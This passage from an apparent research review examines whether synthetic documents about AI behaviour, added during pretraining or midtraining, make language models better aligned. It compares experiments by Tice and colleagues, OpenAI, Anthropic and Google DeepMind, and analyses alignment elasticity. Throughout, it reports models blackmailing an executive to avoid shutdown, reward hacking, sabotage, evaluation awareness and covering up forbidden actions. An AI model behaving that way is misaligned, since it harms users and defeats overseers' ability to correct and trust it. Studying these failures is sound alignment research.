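| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 0.26 |
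| Misaligned documents at the end only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 0.23 |

For the main model with aligned documents, the ratio is 0.81, or 0.87 on the textbook questions. This is higher than the 0.69 obtained by mixing two different prompts. The ratio still depends on the choice of prompt, since the gap after post-training was 29 points with this prompt but 22 when the system prompt contained only instructions for answering.

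The first row matters most for interpreting the ratio because it shows that this post-training hardly affected the behaviour the questions measure. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by less than four points, and most of the apparent improvement from 45% to 34% came from the prompt that asked for good behaviour. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about users who ask for something dangerous or abusive, whereas the questions are about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that it explains why the model with aligned documents got slightly worse.

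So 0.81 is good evidence that the effect survives a large amount of training on other things, but much weaker evidence that it would survive training on these same choices, or that it would still matter if post-training had taught the unfiltered model to choose well. This also limits the study as evidence against the AI Futures Project, whose argument was about post-training that does address the behaviour. The filtered model is a better reply to the group's point about prominence, because web text that nobody had concentrated or written for the purpose made a difference of 14 points, and about 10 of them remained after post-training.

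### Misaligned documents and a better-behaved assistant

After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout made harmful choices less often than the unfiltered model. Its rate fell from 51% to 27%, while the unfiltered model finished at 41%. On the textbook questions, both base models started at 40%, but after post-training the model trained on misaligned documents was at 19% and the unfiltered model at 39%. The size of the −2.3 ratio means little because the initial gap was only six points, but the reversal is large.

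Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with the toxic forum text, early training on text about bad conduct may have made that conduct easier to suppress in post-training. The synthetic documents may be especially effective because each one also explains why the AI system avoided the alternative action. A model trained on millions of them should have become good at recognising which of two actions is misaligned, so post-training would only have to change which one it picks.

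The two models trained on misaligned documents late in training fit this account less well. They ended up at 47% and 48%, worse than the unfiltered model. If the account is right, a model may need many such documents early on to form a clear concept of misconduct, while a smaller number at the end mostly teaches it to choose badly. But the model trained on them throughout had eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

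The improvement also began before post-training. During the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model's rate of harmful choices fell substantially, although misaligned documents still made up about 1% of its text. Multiple-choice questions were new at this stage, so learning the test format may have contributed to the drop. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup to explain it. They trained this model only once, so the natural check would be to train it again. They estimate that each model costs about $35,000, which is affordable for a company but a real expense for a small research group.

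### Adding the documents at the end

The two late schedules matter in practice because developers would rather not retrain a model from scratch to change its behaviour. Each used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the model trained on them throughout. Inserting the documents at the latest stage had the largest effect on the base model, lowering harmful choices to below 1%.

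After post-training, with no system prompt beyond the instructions for answering, the rates were 13.2% with aligned documents throughout and 15.2% with aligned documents only at the end. Using less than a tenth as much aligned text, all of it late in training, was therefore nearly as effective. A commenter on an early draft that Tice and colleagues posted online guessed that the benefit came mainly from the content of the data rather than its order, and this comparison supports that guess.

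Adding the documents only during midtraining worked less well, at 24.2%, although the model read the same documents as in the final stage. This may be because they made up about 1% of the text in midtraining and half of it in the final stage. The early documents seem to have persisted better, with a ratio of 0.81 against 0.54 and 0.61, but again the model had read many more of them.

### Further training on harmless and harmful data

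Some researchers have argued that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining when later training disturbs them, which they call alignment elasticity. To test for this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. The models' rates of harmful choices stayed close to their post-training levels, whatever their pretraining data.

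The early draft had reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning, the unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents seemed to return to their base-model rates, while the other two stayed well behaved. With six times as much fine-tuning, the pattern disappeared. The final result is more believable but less informative than it looks, because post-training had barely improved the unfiltered model and benign fine-tuning therefore had little to undo. In the experiments by Maini and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning on mathematics problems undid safety training that had worked extremely well.

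The result was much clearer for harmful fine-tuning, where no version of the pretraining data consistently gave better protection than the others. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on conversations in which an assistant gives bad medical advice, encourages risky investments or recommends dangerous sports. All four showed emergent misalignment, meaning that they behaved badly in many situations after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. After fine-tuning on the investment examples, the model with aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

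These fine-tuning examples were unrelated to AI systems or oversight, yet they also made the models choose harmful actions much more often on the researchers' own questions. The aligned documents had therefore produced a tendency that survived training on hundreds of millions of tokens of code and quizzes, but not on a narrow set of bad advice. A few examples of the wrong kind also easily redirected the charter model tested by Baines and colleagues.

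More targeted documents may not help. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied a 70-billion-parameter assistant that tends to become broadly misaligned after it learns to reward hack. To try to break this link, they trained the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. The model then seemed to accept this view. It described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating.

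The researchers then trained the model on coding problems with incorrect tests, which it learned to pass by cheating. It became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Putting the same message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misalignment.

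In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models trained on them did adopt those views once they had learned to cheat. They conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override one the model already has. If the link between harmful advice and general bad conduct comes from a huge amount of ordinary text, that difficulty would explain why the aligned documents failed to protect Tice and colleagues' models. However, Jose and Stastny started from a finished assistant, and the same documents might work differently earlier in training.

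### The cost in general ability

After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% across seven tests of general ability. The model trained on aligned documents throughout averaged 45%, and the two trained on them late averaged 47%. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, and on average it is fairly small, but accuracy fell by 11 points on two of the tests. On one of these, a two-choice test of physical common sense called PIQA, it fell from 66% to 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

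Much of this may be variation between training runs. When the researchers added aligned documents throughout a filtered corpus instead, the PIQA score stayed at 66%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 35% to 24%. It's hard to see why the same documents would damage common sense in one corpus and mathematics in another.

The same kind of variation presumably affects the rates of harmful choices. The researchers trained each model once, and their error bars cover only differences in how they worded and ordered the questions. A 36-point gap between two base models is very unlikely to be noise, but the six-point effect of the misaligned documents could be.

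### How broad the effect was

Tice and colleagues also tried adding two sets of fiction during midtraining. One consisted of classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The other consisted of stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, and the researchers then told the model that it was that being. Both sets worked much less well than the documents based on the test scenarios, even though the rewritten novels came to about 880 million tokens and those documents to 500 million.

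The commenter on the early draft suspected that much of the main effect came from the documents resembling the questions. Tice and colleagues replied that the stories are mostly plot and scenery, and contain perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave. Both explanations could be true. A developer could test them by writing documents that describe AI behaviour just as densely, but in situations unlike any in the questions. If those documents worked equally well, the case for a real disposition would be much stronger.

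The aligned documents lowered the base models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a standard personality questionnaire but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the negative traits. The models' choices in high-stakes scenarios, which are closer to the content of the documents than the questionnaire is, stayed different.

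The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model chose the harmful action on 13.6% of article questions, and its predecessor on 13.0%. Neither was trained on the aligned documents, but both did about as well as the model that was, which chose the harmful action on 12.4%. Olmo 3 had about twelve times as much pretraining as that model and a fuller version of the same post-training. These questions are easy for a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time when asked to be harmless, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. A better-trained model might therefore gain little from the documents on this test, even if they changed its behaviour in harder situations.

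Models of this size can't reliably carry out long tasks with tools, so Tice and colleagues describe their results as a measure of propensity rather than of what a model would actually do. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which the AI Futures Project expects to be the source of more and more of a model's values. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, a later research agenda from the non-profit behind the study, makes persistence through reinforcement learning its central question. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tested the same documents in a model that later learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

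## Larger models: findings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to improve much more capable models with documents about AI behaviour. In March, OpenAI reported that such documents made no consistent difference to how its model behaved in chats or agent tasks. In May, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that documents had cut an Anthropic model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. The documents, the later training and most of the tests were different, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Both laboratories found an improvement in the one scenario they both used.

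### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions of it. It trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents in which an AI system chooses well, about 340 million tokens. It trained the second on the same number of documents in which the AI system chooses badly. The third skipped this stage. OpenAI mixed in no other text, whereas the documents made up only about 1% of the data in Tice and colleagues' midtraining.

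OpenAI then trained all three versions with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, rewarding verifiably correct answers. It left out safety training because that could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. The finished versions were about equally good at science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability probably don't explain any differences in behavior.

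Comparing the first two versions shows whether the behavior of the AI systems in the documents makes a difference, and comparing either one with the third shows whether reading such documents at all does.

| Test | Good documents against bad ones | Documents against none |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' two-option questions | Good documents better | Good documents better, bad ones worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, and each kind better on one | Same or better on all seven |
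| Agent tasks, on average | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the two-option questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' models, and all three chose well far more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. A capable model already answers these questions well, so the documents could improve its answers only a little.

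OpenAI isn't entirely consistent about how long this effect lasted. In the summary, the researchers write that the damage from the bad documents tended to disappear with reasoning training, but in the detailed results they report a clear difference between the three versions. The version with bad documents first improved during reinforcement learning and then got worse again, so the result may depend on when the model is tested.

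The chat tests were much less like the documents. One used real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, that reliably tempt a model to deceive the user. Another gave the model a chance to remove safety checks while making a system more efficient. If the documents had given the model a general disposition, the version trained on good documents should have done better than the version trained on bad ones on most of these tests. It did better only in the blackmail scenario. On a benchmark about difficult decisions that affect people's long-term wellbeing, the version trained on bad documents did better.

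The agent tests included programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, for example because the required running time is unachievable. Other tasks let the model break rules in secret or underperform on purpose. The version with good documents did best on a test of collusion between agents and a test of falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved verifying long documents.

Later training had a larger effect than the documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, even though it rewarded only success at reasoning problems. The AI Futures Project had expected reinforcement learning to matter more than the corpus, as it did here, but had also worried that training on hard problems would make models pursue success by any means. On these tests, the training seems to have made the model better behaved.

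### Why bad examples might help

The most puzzling result is that adding documents about badly behaved AI systems never made the model do worse on the chat tests than adding no documents, and sometimes made it do substantially better. OpenAI says it has no good explanation. Its main suggestion is that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good conduct more efficiently during reinforcement learning. This would resemble the result with 4chan text and fit Tice and colleagues' finding that misaligned documents spread throughout pretraining led to a better-behaved assistant.

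The reinforcement learning in this experiment contained no safety examples, so it isn't obvious what good conduct the model was learning more efficiently. It did learn something, since the chat scores rose. This is a guess, but a model that reasons at greater length may be more likely to notice that an action would be harmful, and the documents may make it quicker to notice.

OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility of evaluation awareness, in which a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Many of the documents could teach a model to recognise tests. One that OpenAI reproduces is a mock news feature about a controlled study in which researchers watch how an AI monitor responds to a security flaw in another system's code. A model that has read thousands of such articles might recognise a contrived blackmail scenario as a test.

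The extra training itself may also have helped, since the third version was trained on 340 million fewer tokens than the others. Training a fourth version on the same amount of neutral text about AI, such as product reviews and engineering manuals, would help separate these explanations. So would measuring how often each version identifies a prompt as a possible test.

OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says a different intervention might have worked. The documents could have explained the company's rules for its models or demonstrated reasoning about those rules. OpenAI could also have used more documents or introduced them earlier, during pretraining.

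### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic's experiments grew out of a problem with its own products. In 2025, the company published a scenario in which an AI system with access to a firm's email discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. According to *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of attempts. The researchers call scenarios like this honeypots because they tempt the model with a harmful way to reach its goal.

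Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know whether documents that never mention such scenarios could change what the model does in them. They had a language model write documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. Some imitated blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, while others discussed the constitution at length. The instructions asked for varied tones, so some documents criticised the constitution, but none were allowed to show Claude violating it.

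The researchers also generated stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In a later set, the narration described the character's reasons and feelings, including how it set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations. Many of these stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users.

The researchers trained base models on the documents and then on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts, so that the models could hold conversations. They trained comparison models on the transcripts alone. Anthropic had pretrained all the models before it published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in their pretraining data.

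Even 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misconduct in the honeypots. A broader collection of more than 300 million tokens, mostly about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large collection with more emphasis on positive stories produced the lowest rate, 19%. In a direct comparison, adding about 12,000 of the psychologically detailed stories to the other documents lowered the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories matters, and they accept any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might work as well.

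More text helped throughout the range tested, up to about 350 million tokens. The smaller collections weren't random samples of the larger ones, which slightly confounds the comparison.

A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. To check this, the researchers compared models trained on different collections of documents. Those that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the content to some extent, but the evidence is fairly weak because training on more documents could improve recall and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. That gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model, so a model can know how Claude is supposed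 to behave without fully behaving that way.

Documents weren't the only training that carried over to new situations. In a separate set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations and measured the average rate of misconduct in three honeypots:

| Fine-tuning data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
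| Similar temptations, with answers that discuss the assistant's values | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up to about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is the most striking because the user in those conversations faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the explanation.

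These rates aren't directly comparable with the document results, which started from a different model and a much higher rate of blackmail. Still, training on good advice had a very large effect with a hundredth as much text. A developer who wants broad changes in behavior may get more from careful fine-tuning than from adding documents to the corpus, although the two can be combined.

### Falling back on pretraining

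Kutasov and colleagues suggest that documents help because a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect when safety training doesn't cover a situation. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This differs greatly from a scenario where an AI agent reads a company's email and finds evidence of an affair. The scenario's prompt also looks like the opening of a thriller, and the pretraining data includes many stories about what an AI character does next. The mixture formula makes the same prediction for an ideal predictor.

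In a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The researchers infer that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model departed from this character when the name changed.

This is good evidence that the safety training was partly tied to the name, but it is less clear what replaces that training when the name changes. The model might fall back on science fiction, or on habits from other parts of post-training, such as persistence in pursuing a goal. The rate was also still quite high for the name "Claude", so departure from the character can't be the whole problem.

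Anthropic also tested whether post-training had caused the blackmail by rewarding the wrong things. It ran a smaller version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a Haiku-class model. Misconduct in the honeypots fell slightly and soon levelled off, which suggests that the alignment training was too weak for these situations but wasn't making the misconduct worse.

The test doesn't rule out the rest of post-training as a cause. Kutasov and colleagues also considered that training for capabilities, such as coding, might generalise badly, but rejected this partly because conduct improved during reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it can't show what happens when a model is rewarded for finishing a difficult job.

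The stories' success also fits the theory, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Removing stories about hostile AI from a corpus would test the theory more directly. The closest available example is Tice and colleagues' filtered model, which is much smaller. Its results suggest that pretraining plays a part.

If gaps in safety training are the problem, filling them should help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to harmlessness tasks that consisted of simple chats. Although the tools were useless for the task and the user's request stayed the same, the model's behavior in the honeypots improved slightly but significantly faster during reinforcement learning.

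### Four starting points for reinforcement learning

The documents would be of little practical use if reinforcement learning erased their effect. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model:

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chats and agent tasks, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless uses |
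| 2 | Yes | Same as version 1 |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples focused on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | Answers to users' questions about the model's values and beliefs |

Anthropic then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. Along the way, it tested the models with the honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated assessment of their general conduct. Anthropic reports that the versions that started out better behaved kept their lead on all three, and that they were also more likely to do something admirable, not just to avoid misconduct.

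Versions 1 and 2 give the cleanest comparison because only the documents differ. Version 2's lead over version 1 is the best evidence so far that the documents' effect can persist after reinforcement learning in a capable model, even in situations the documents don't describe.

A model can keep its lead even if the gap shrinks, so the persistence ratio could still be well below 1. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that the documents interact positively with reinforcement learning, which is a stronger claim than persistence. A larger final gap would be the clearest support for it. A better final model would be weaker evidence, because the documents and reinforcement learning could each have improved the model separately.

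The reinforcement learning also encouraged the same behavior as the documents, so this is a fairly easy test of persistence, as it was for the models that read some music in pretraining and then trained on music. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

Results from released models are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic began using its new methods with Opus 4.5, but it also made many other changes to its data and rewards, so nobody can tell from the released models how much the documents contributed.

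### Where the two designs differ

The two experiments differ in nearly every respect except the amount of text:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Content | AI systems choosing well or badly in safety scenarios | Claude's constitution, and stories of admirable AI systems |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | 14 million to about 350 million tokens |
| Safety training afterwards | None | Some, and much more in two of the four versions |
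| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding and reasoning questions | Harmlessness tasks |
| Comparison models | No documents, and documents about bad conduct | No documents |
| Tests | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks | Honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated assessment |

The amount of text is the easiest explanation to rule out for why OpenAI and Anthropic got such different results. Anthropic saw improvement with a small fraction of the text that OpenAI used, and their largest collections were about the same size. More text might still have helped OpenAI.

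Differences in content could explain much of the difference in results. Anthropic's documents describe a whole character across many kinds of situation, and much of the text is about Claude by name. OpenAI's documents describe assorted AI systems facing a narrower set of dilemmas, and its model may not have connected them with itself. Each of OpenAI's documents does explain why the AI system avoided the other option, so the presence of reasons isn't the difference. Using the model's name can't be essential either, because Anthropic's first set of stories was meant to change expectations about AI systems other than Claude.

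Safety training is an equally plausible explanation. The documents may do little by themselves but make later safety training more effective by giving the model a clear idea of the character that the training is meant to produce. In that case, Anthropic's experiment would show a benefit, and OpenAI's would show almost none because it included no safety training. Leaving out safety training was reasonable if OpenAI wanted to isolate the effect of the documents, but companies don't release models without it, so the result may underestimate the documents' practical value.

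The kind of reinforcement learning matters for a similar reason. Harmlessness tasks reward the conduct that the documents describe, while mathematics problems neither reward nor penalise it. Long training on mathematics might let the conduct fade, or might improve all the models until the differences between them are too small to see. OpenAI's chat results look more like the latter.

The laboratories' findings also differ partly because they used different tests. Anthropic's headline figure comes from the blackmail scenario. OpenAI used a slightly adapted version, and it was the only chat test on which training on good documents gave better results than training on bad documents or none, so the laboratories agree on the direction of the effect in this scenario. If OpenAI had tested only blackmail, its conclusion would probably have been more positive. Anthropic might have found more mixed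 results with OpenAI's wider set of tests, although scores on its own automated assessment also improved.

In OpenAI's experiment, even documents about misconduct improved some scores. Part of Anthropic's improvement might likewise come from training on a lot of text about AI ethics, whatever the AI systems in it do, and Anthropic's design can't rule this out. The extra benefit of adding stories suggests that content matters, but measuring how much would require a version trained on an equal amount of neutral or hostile text.

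The most useful experiment missing from both laboratories' work would vary document content and later training together, starting from a single base model. One pair of models would train on Tice and colleagues' documents, a second pair on the constitution documents, and a third on neither, as a baseline. In each pair, one model would then train only on reasoning problems, while the other would also have safety training. All six would take the same tests. If only the constitution documents helped, and did so under both kinds of later training, their content would be the likely explanation. If both sets of documents helped only alongside safety training, the explanation would be the interaction between the documents and that training.

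### Gemini's traits and their source in fine-tuning

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, on the usual Gemini data. On ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, a reward hacking task and 50,000 real user prompts, the resulting models behaved very similarly to the released ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

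The team had not expected this result and warns that it may not apply to other developers or to future Gemini models. The comparison also does not show how much of the result comes from pretraining, because every model in it had the same pretraining and the same kind of fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's June 2026 follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, comes closer to separating the two. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: blackmailing in the fictional scenario, expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong, and doubting that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise recent documents.

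The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, changing only which model wrote the answers. The blackmail and the confusion about dates remained with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with the answers from the Olmo data, which came from two other models. Answers from two further models gave some support to the same pattern, as the fine-tuned model's scores tended to follow those of the model that wrote the answers.

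The model trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often, as a less capable model might, but this explains only part of the change. It also had the lowest rate of blackmail among the cases in which it did notice the opportunity.

Distress, by contrast, fell when the team changed the prompts, and it hardly depended on who wrote the answers. There is apparently no single "Gemini character" that comes with all three traits.

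If the answers cause a trait, deleting the worst ones should remove it. The team tried this with 540 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer involved role-play:

| Answers to the 540 role-play prompts | Answers to the other 9,460 prompts | Blackmail after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, because the team deleted the prompts | Gemini's | Still present |

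The same thing happened with the confusion about dates. Replacing Gemini's answers removed it, but deleting the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect.

Deletion leaves the model without guidance on role-play, so it generalizes from the remaining Gemini answers. These may contain milder forms of the same habit or suggest the kind of assistant that would have it, but the team doesn't yet know which. Replacement works better because it shows the model a different way to respond. Similarly, removing text about AI helped Tice and colleagues' base models much less than adding good examples did.

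The role-play explanation for blackmail is tentative, because almost every partial swap the team tried changed the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which one of the models had refused, was enough to increase it. The confusion about dates was easier to trace, because only the prompts that mentioned dates had an unusually large effect.

These findings complicate Anthropic's account of blackmail. If a model simply fell back on pretraining in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover, changing the source of the ordinary fine-tuning answers should have made little difference. Both accounts could still be partly right. Pretraining may supply the character of an AI that blackmails people, while the style of the fine-tuning answers determines how readily the model plays it. In that case, a developer could improve the pretraining corpus and then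 lose some of the benefit by fine-tuning on answers from a model with the old habits.

Anthropic has become more cautious about how far such training carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was assessing alignment training in general and did not report a new test of documents, but Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its released models for some time. Lindsey notes that Claude and other AI systems have nevertheless attacked real people and systems with cyber exploits and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These situations are quite unlike a fictional executive's inbox.

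## When later training disagrees with the earlier documents

Anthropic's documents kept their effect through reinforcement learning that rewarded the same conduct. But fine-tuning data can contain examples that conflict with the documents, perhaps without the developer noticing. One prediction is that the larger body of text then determines the model's behaviour, so the model drifts back towards its pretraining whenever further training disturbs it. The opposite prediction is that the most recent training determines it, even if that training uses very little data.

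### Elasticity: training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the first prediction mathematically by treating training as data compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, a computer can store that token in 1 bit, while a token with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. The sum of −log₂ p over a whole text is the size of the compressed file, which is the training loss in different units. On this view, a model trained on several datasets is one compressor for all of them.

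One analysis represents each dataset as a tree of possible texts with a probability on every branch, and assumes that a larger model can learn the tree to a greater depth. The tree for the combined data is the average of the separate trees, weighted by dataset size, much like the mixture formula for an ideal predictor.

The theorem concerns a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment training) and a much smaller third one that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well, at different rates:

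loss of fit to alignment data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. For the chat version of Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 3.4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, k is about 1,700. Further training that raised the loss on the fine-tuning text by 0.17 per token would raise the loss on the pretraining text by only about 0.0001.

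Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness:

force = stiffness₁ × stretch₁ = stiffness₂ × stretch₂

In this analogy, the pretraining and alignment datasets are springs. A spring's stiffness represents the size of its dataset, and its stretch represents how far the model has moved from that dataset. Nearly all the stretch is in the alignment spring. The resulting tendency to return to pretraining is called elasticity.

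A simpler argument gives the same proportion. Suppose a model has reached the lowest possible total loss on both datasets together. No small change to its parameters can then improve the total, so anything it gains on one dataset it has to lose on the other. If one dataset is 1,700 times larger, its loss per token moves 1,700 times less. (The two losses move in opposite directions here, whereas in the theorem both get worse.)

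### Why the order of training matters

That argument and the theorem both depend on the model having trained on the two datasets jointly. Developers instead finish pretraining and then train on the alignment data, usually with little or no pretraining text mixed in.

The prediction could reverse if fine-tuning ran until the loss on the alignment data stopped falling. The model would then be at a minimum of that loss, where a small change to its parameters hardly raises it. It would not be at a minimum for its pretraining text, because fine-tuning would have moved it away from the parameters that fit that text best. A small enough disturbance could therefore harm its fit to the larger pretraining dataset more than its fit to the alignment data. Fine-tuning normally stops before it reaches the minimum, so actual models are presumably somewhere in between.

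Joint compression also gives the same model whichever dataset comes first, but order should matter for a real network. If a developer trained an assistant and then continued training it on a trillion tokens of ordinary web text, it would probably stop behaving like an assistant.

Ji and colleagues say the main weakness of their theory is a different assumption, that the probabilities of texts follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common texts and many rare ones. They also say they have not tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

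### Resistance and rebound

The experiments test two consequences of the theory, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model from that distribution, the faster the model returns to it.

To test whether models resist later training, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on each of three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. Each copy answered a set of new prompts. The researchers then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 when the second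 copy trained on the first copy's answers and 0.202 when the first trained on the second's.

The consistency is impressive, but it has possible explanations other than a return to pretraining. Every copy had already started fine-tuning, so no backward step ended at the pretrained model. Earlier copies may also write more predictable answers, which would lower the loss for any model trained on those answers.

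To test for rebound, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers to risky questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. The fall was steep at the start and soon levelled off. It was steeper for larger models, in a comparison of Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and for models with more pretraining, in a comparison of TinyLlama versions trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

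These results are hard to reconcile with the theorem. Under it, a model's fit to a dataset becomes more durable as the dataset grows, yet the models with ten times as many positive examples lost their good behaviour faster. The negative examples also trained the bad behaviour directly, so a model that learned them quickly would show the same curve whether or not it tended to revert towards pretraining. Training on data that favoured neither behaviour would be a better test of that tendency.

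Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, came closer to that. They fine-tuned two finished assistants on 3,000 harmless instruction examples, chosen in different ways from the same set of 15,000. In one version, they took the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the model most. In another, they took examples with gradients of middling size. Lower divergence means that two models make more similar predictions:

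| Assistant and examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from original assistant | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on 2.1% of attempts against Qwen and 3.2% against Llama. Fine-tuning on the large-gradient examples moved both models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But even after the worst of this training, Llama remained much closer to the assistant model than to the pretrained one, so "reverting to pretraining" would overstate the change.

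Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained parameters. In parts of the last layer, large-gradient examples pointed that way slightly more than the others, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. There was no effect in the middle layers. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, unlike the long ones the assistants normally give, and this mismatch in format may explain much of the damage. Equal amounts of harmless data caused very different amounts of damage, so volume alone can't explain it.

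### A charter against a cheaper crew

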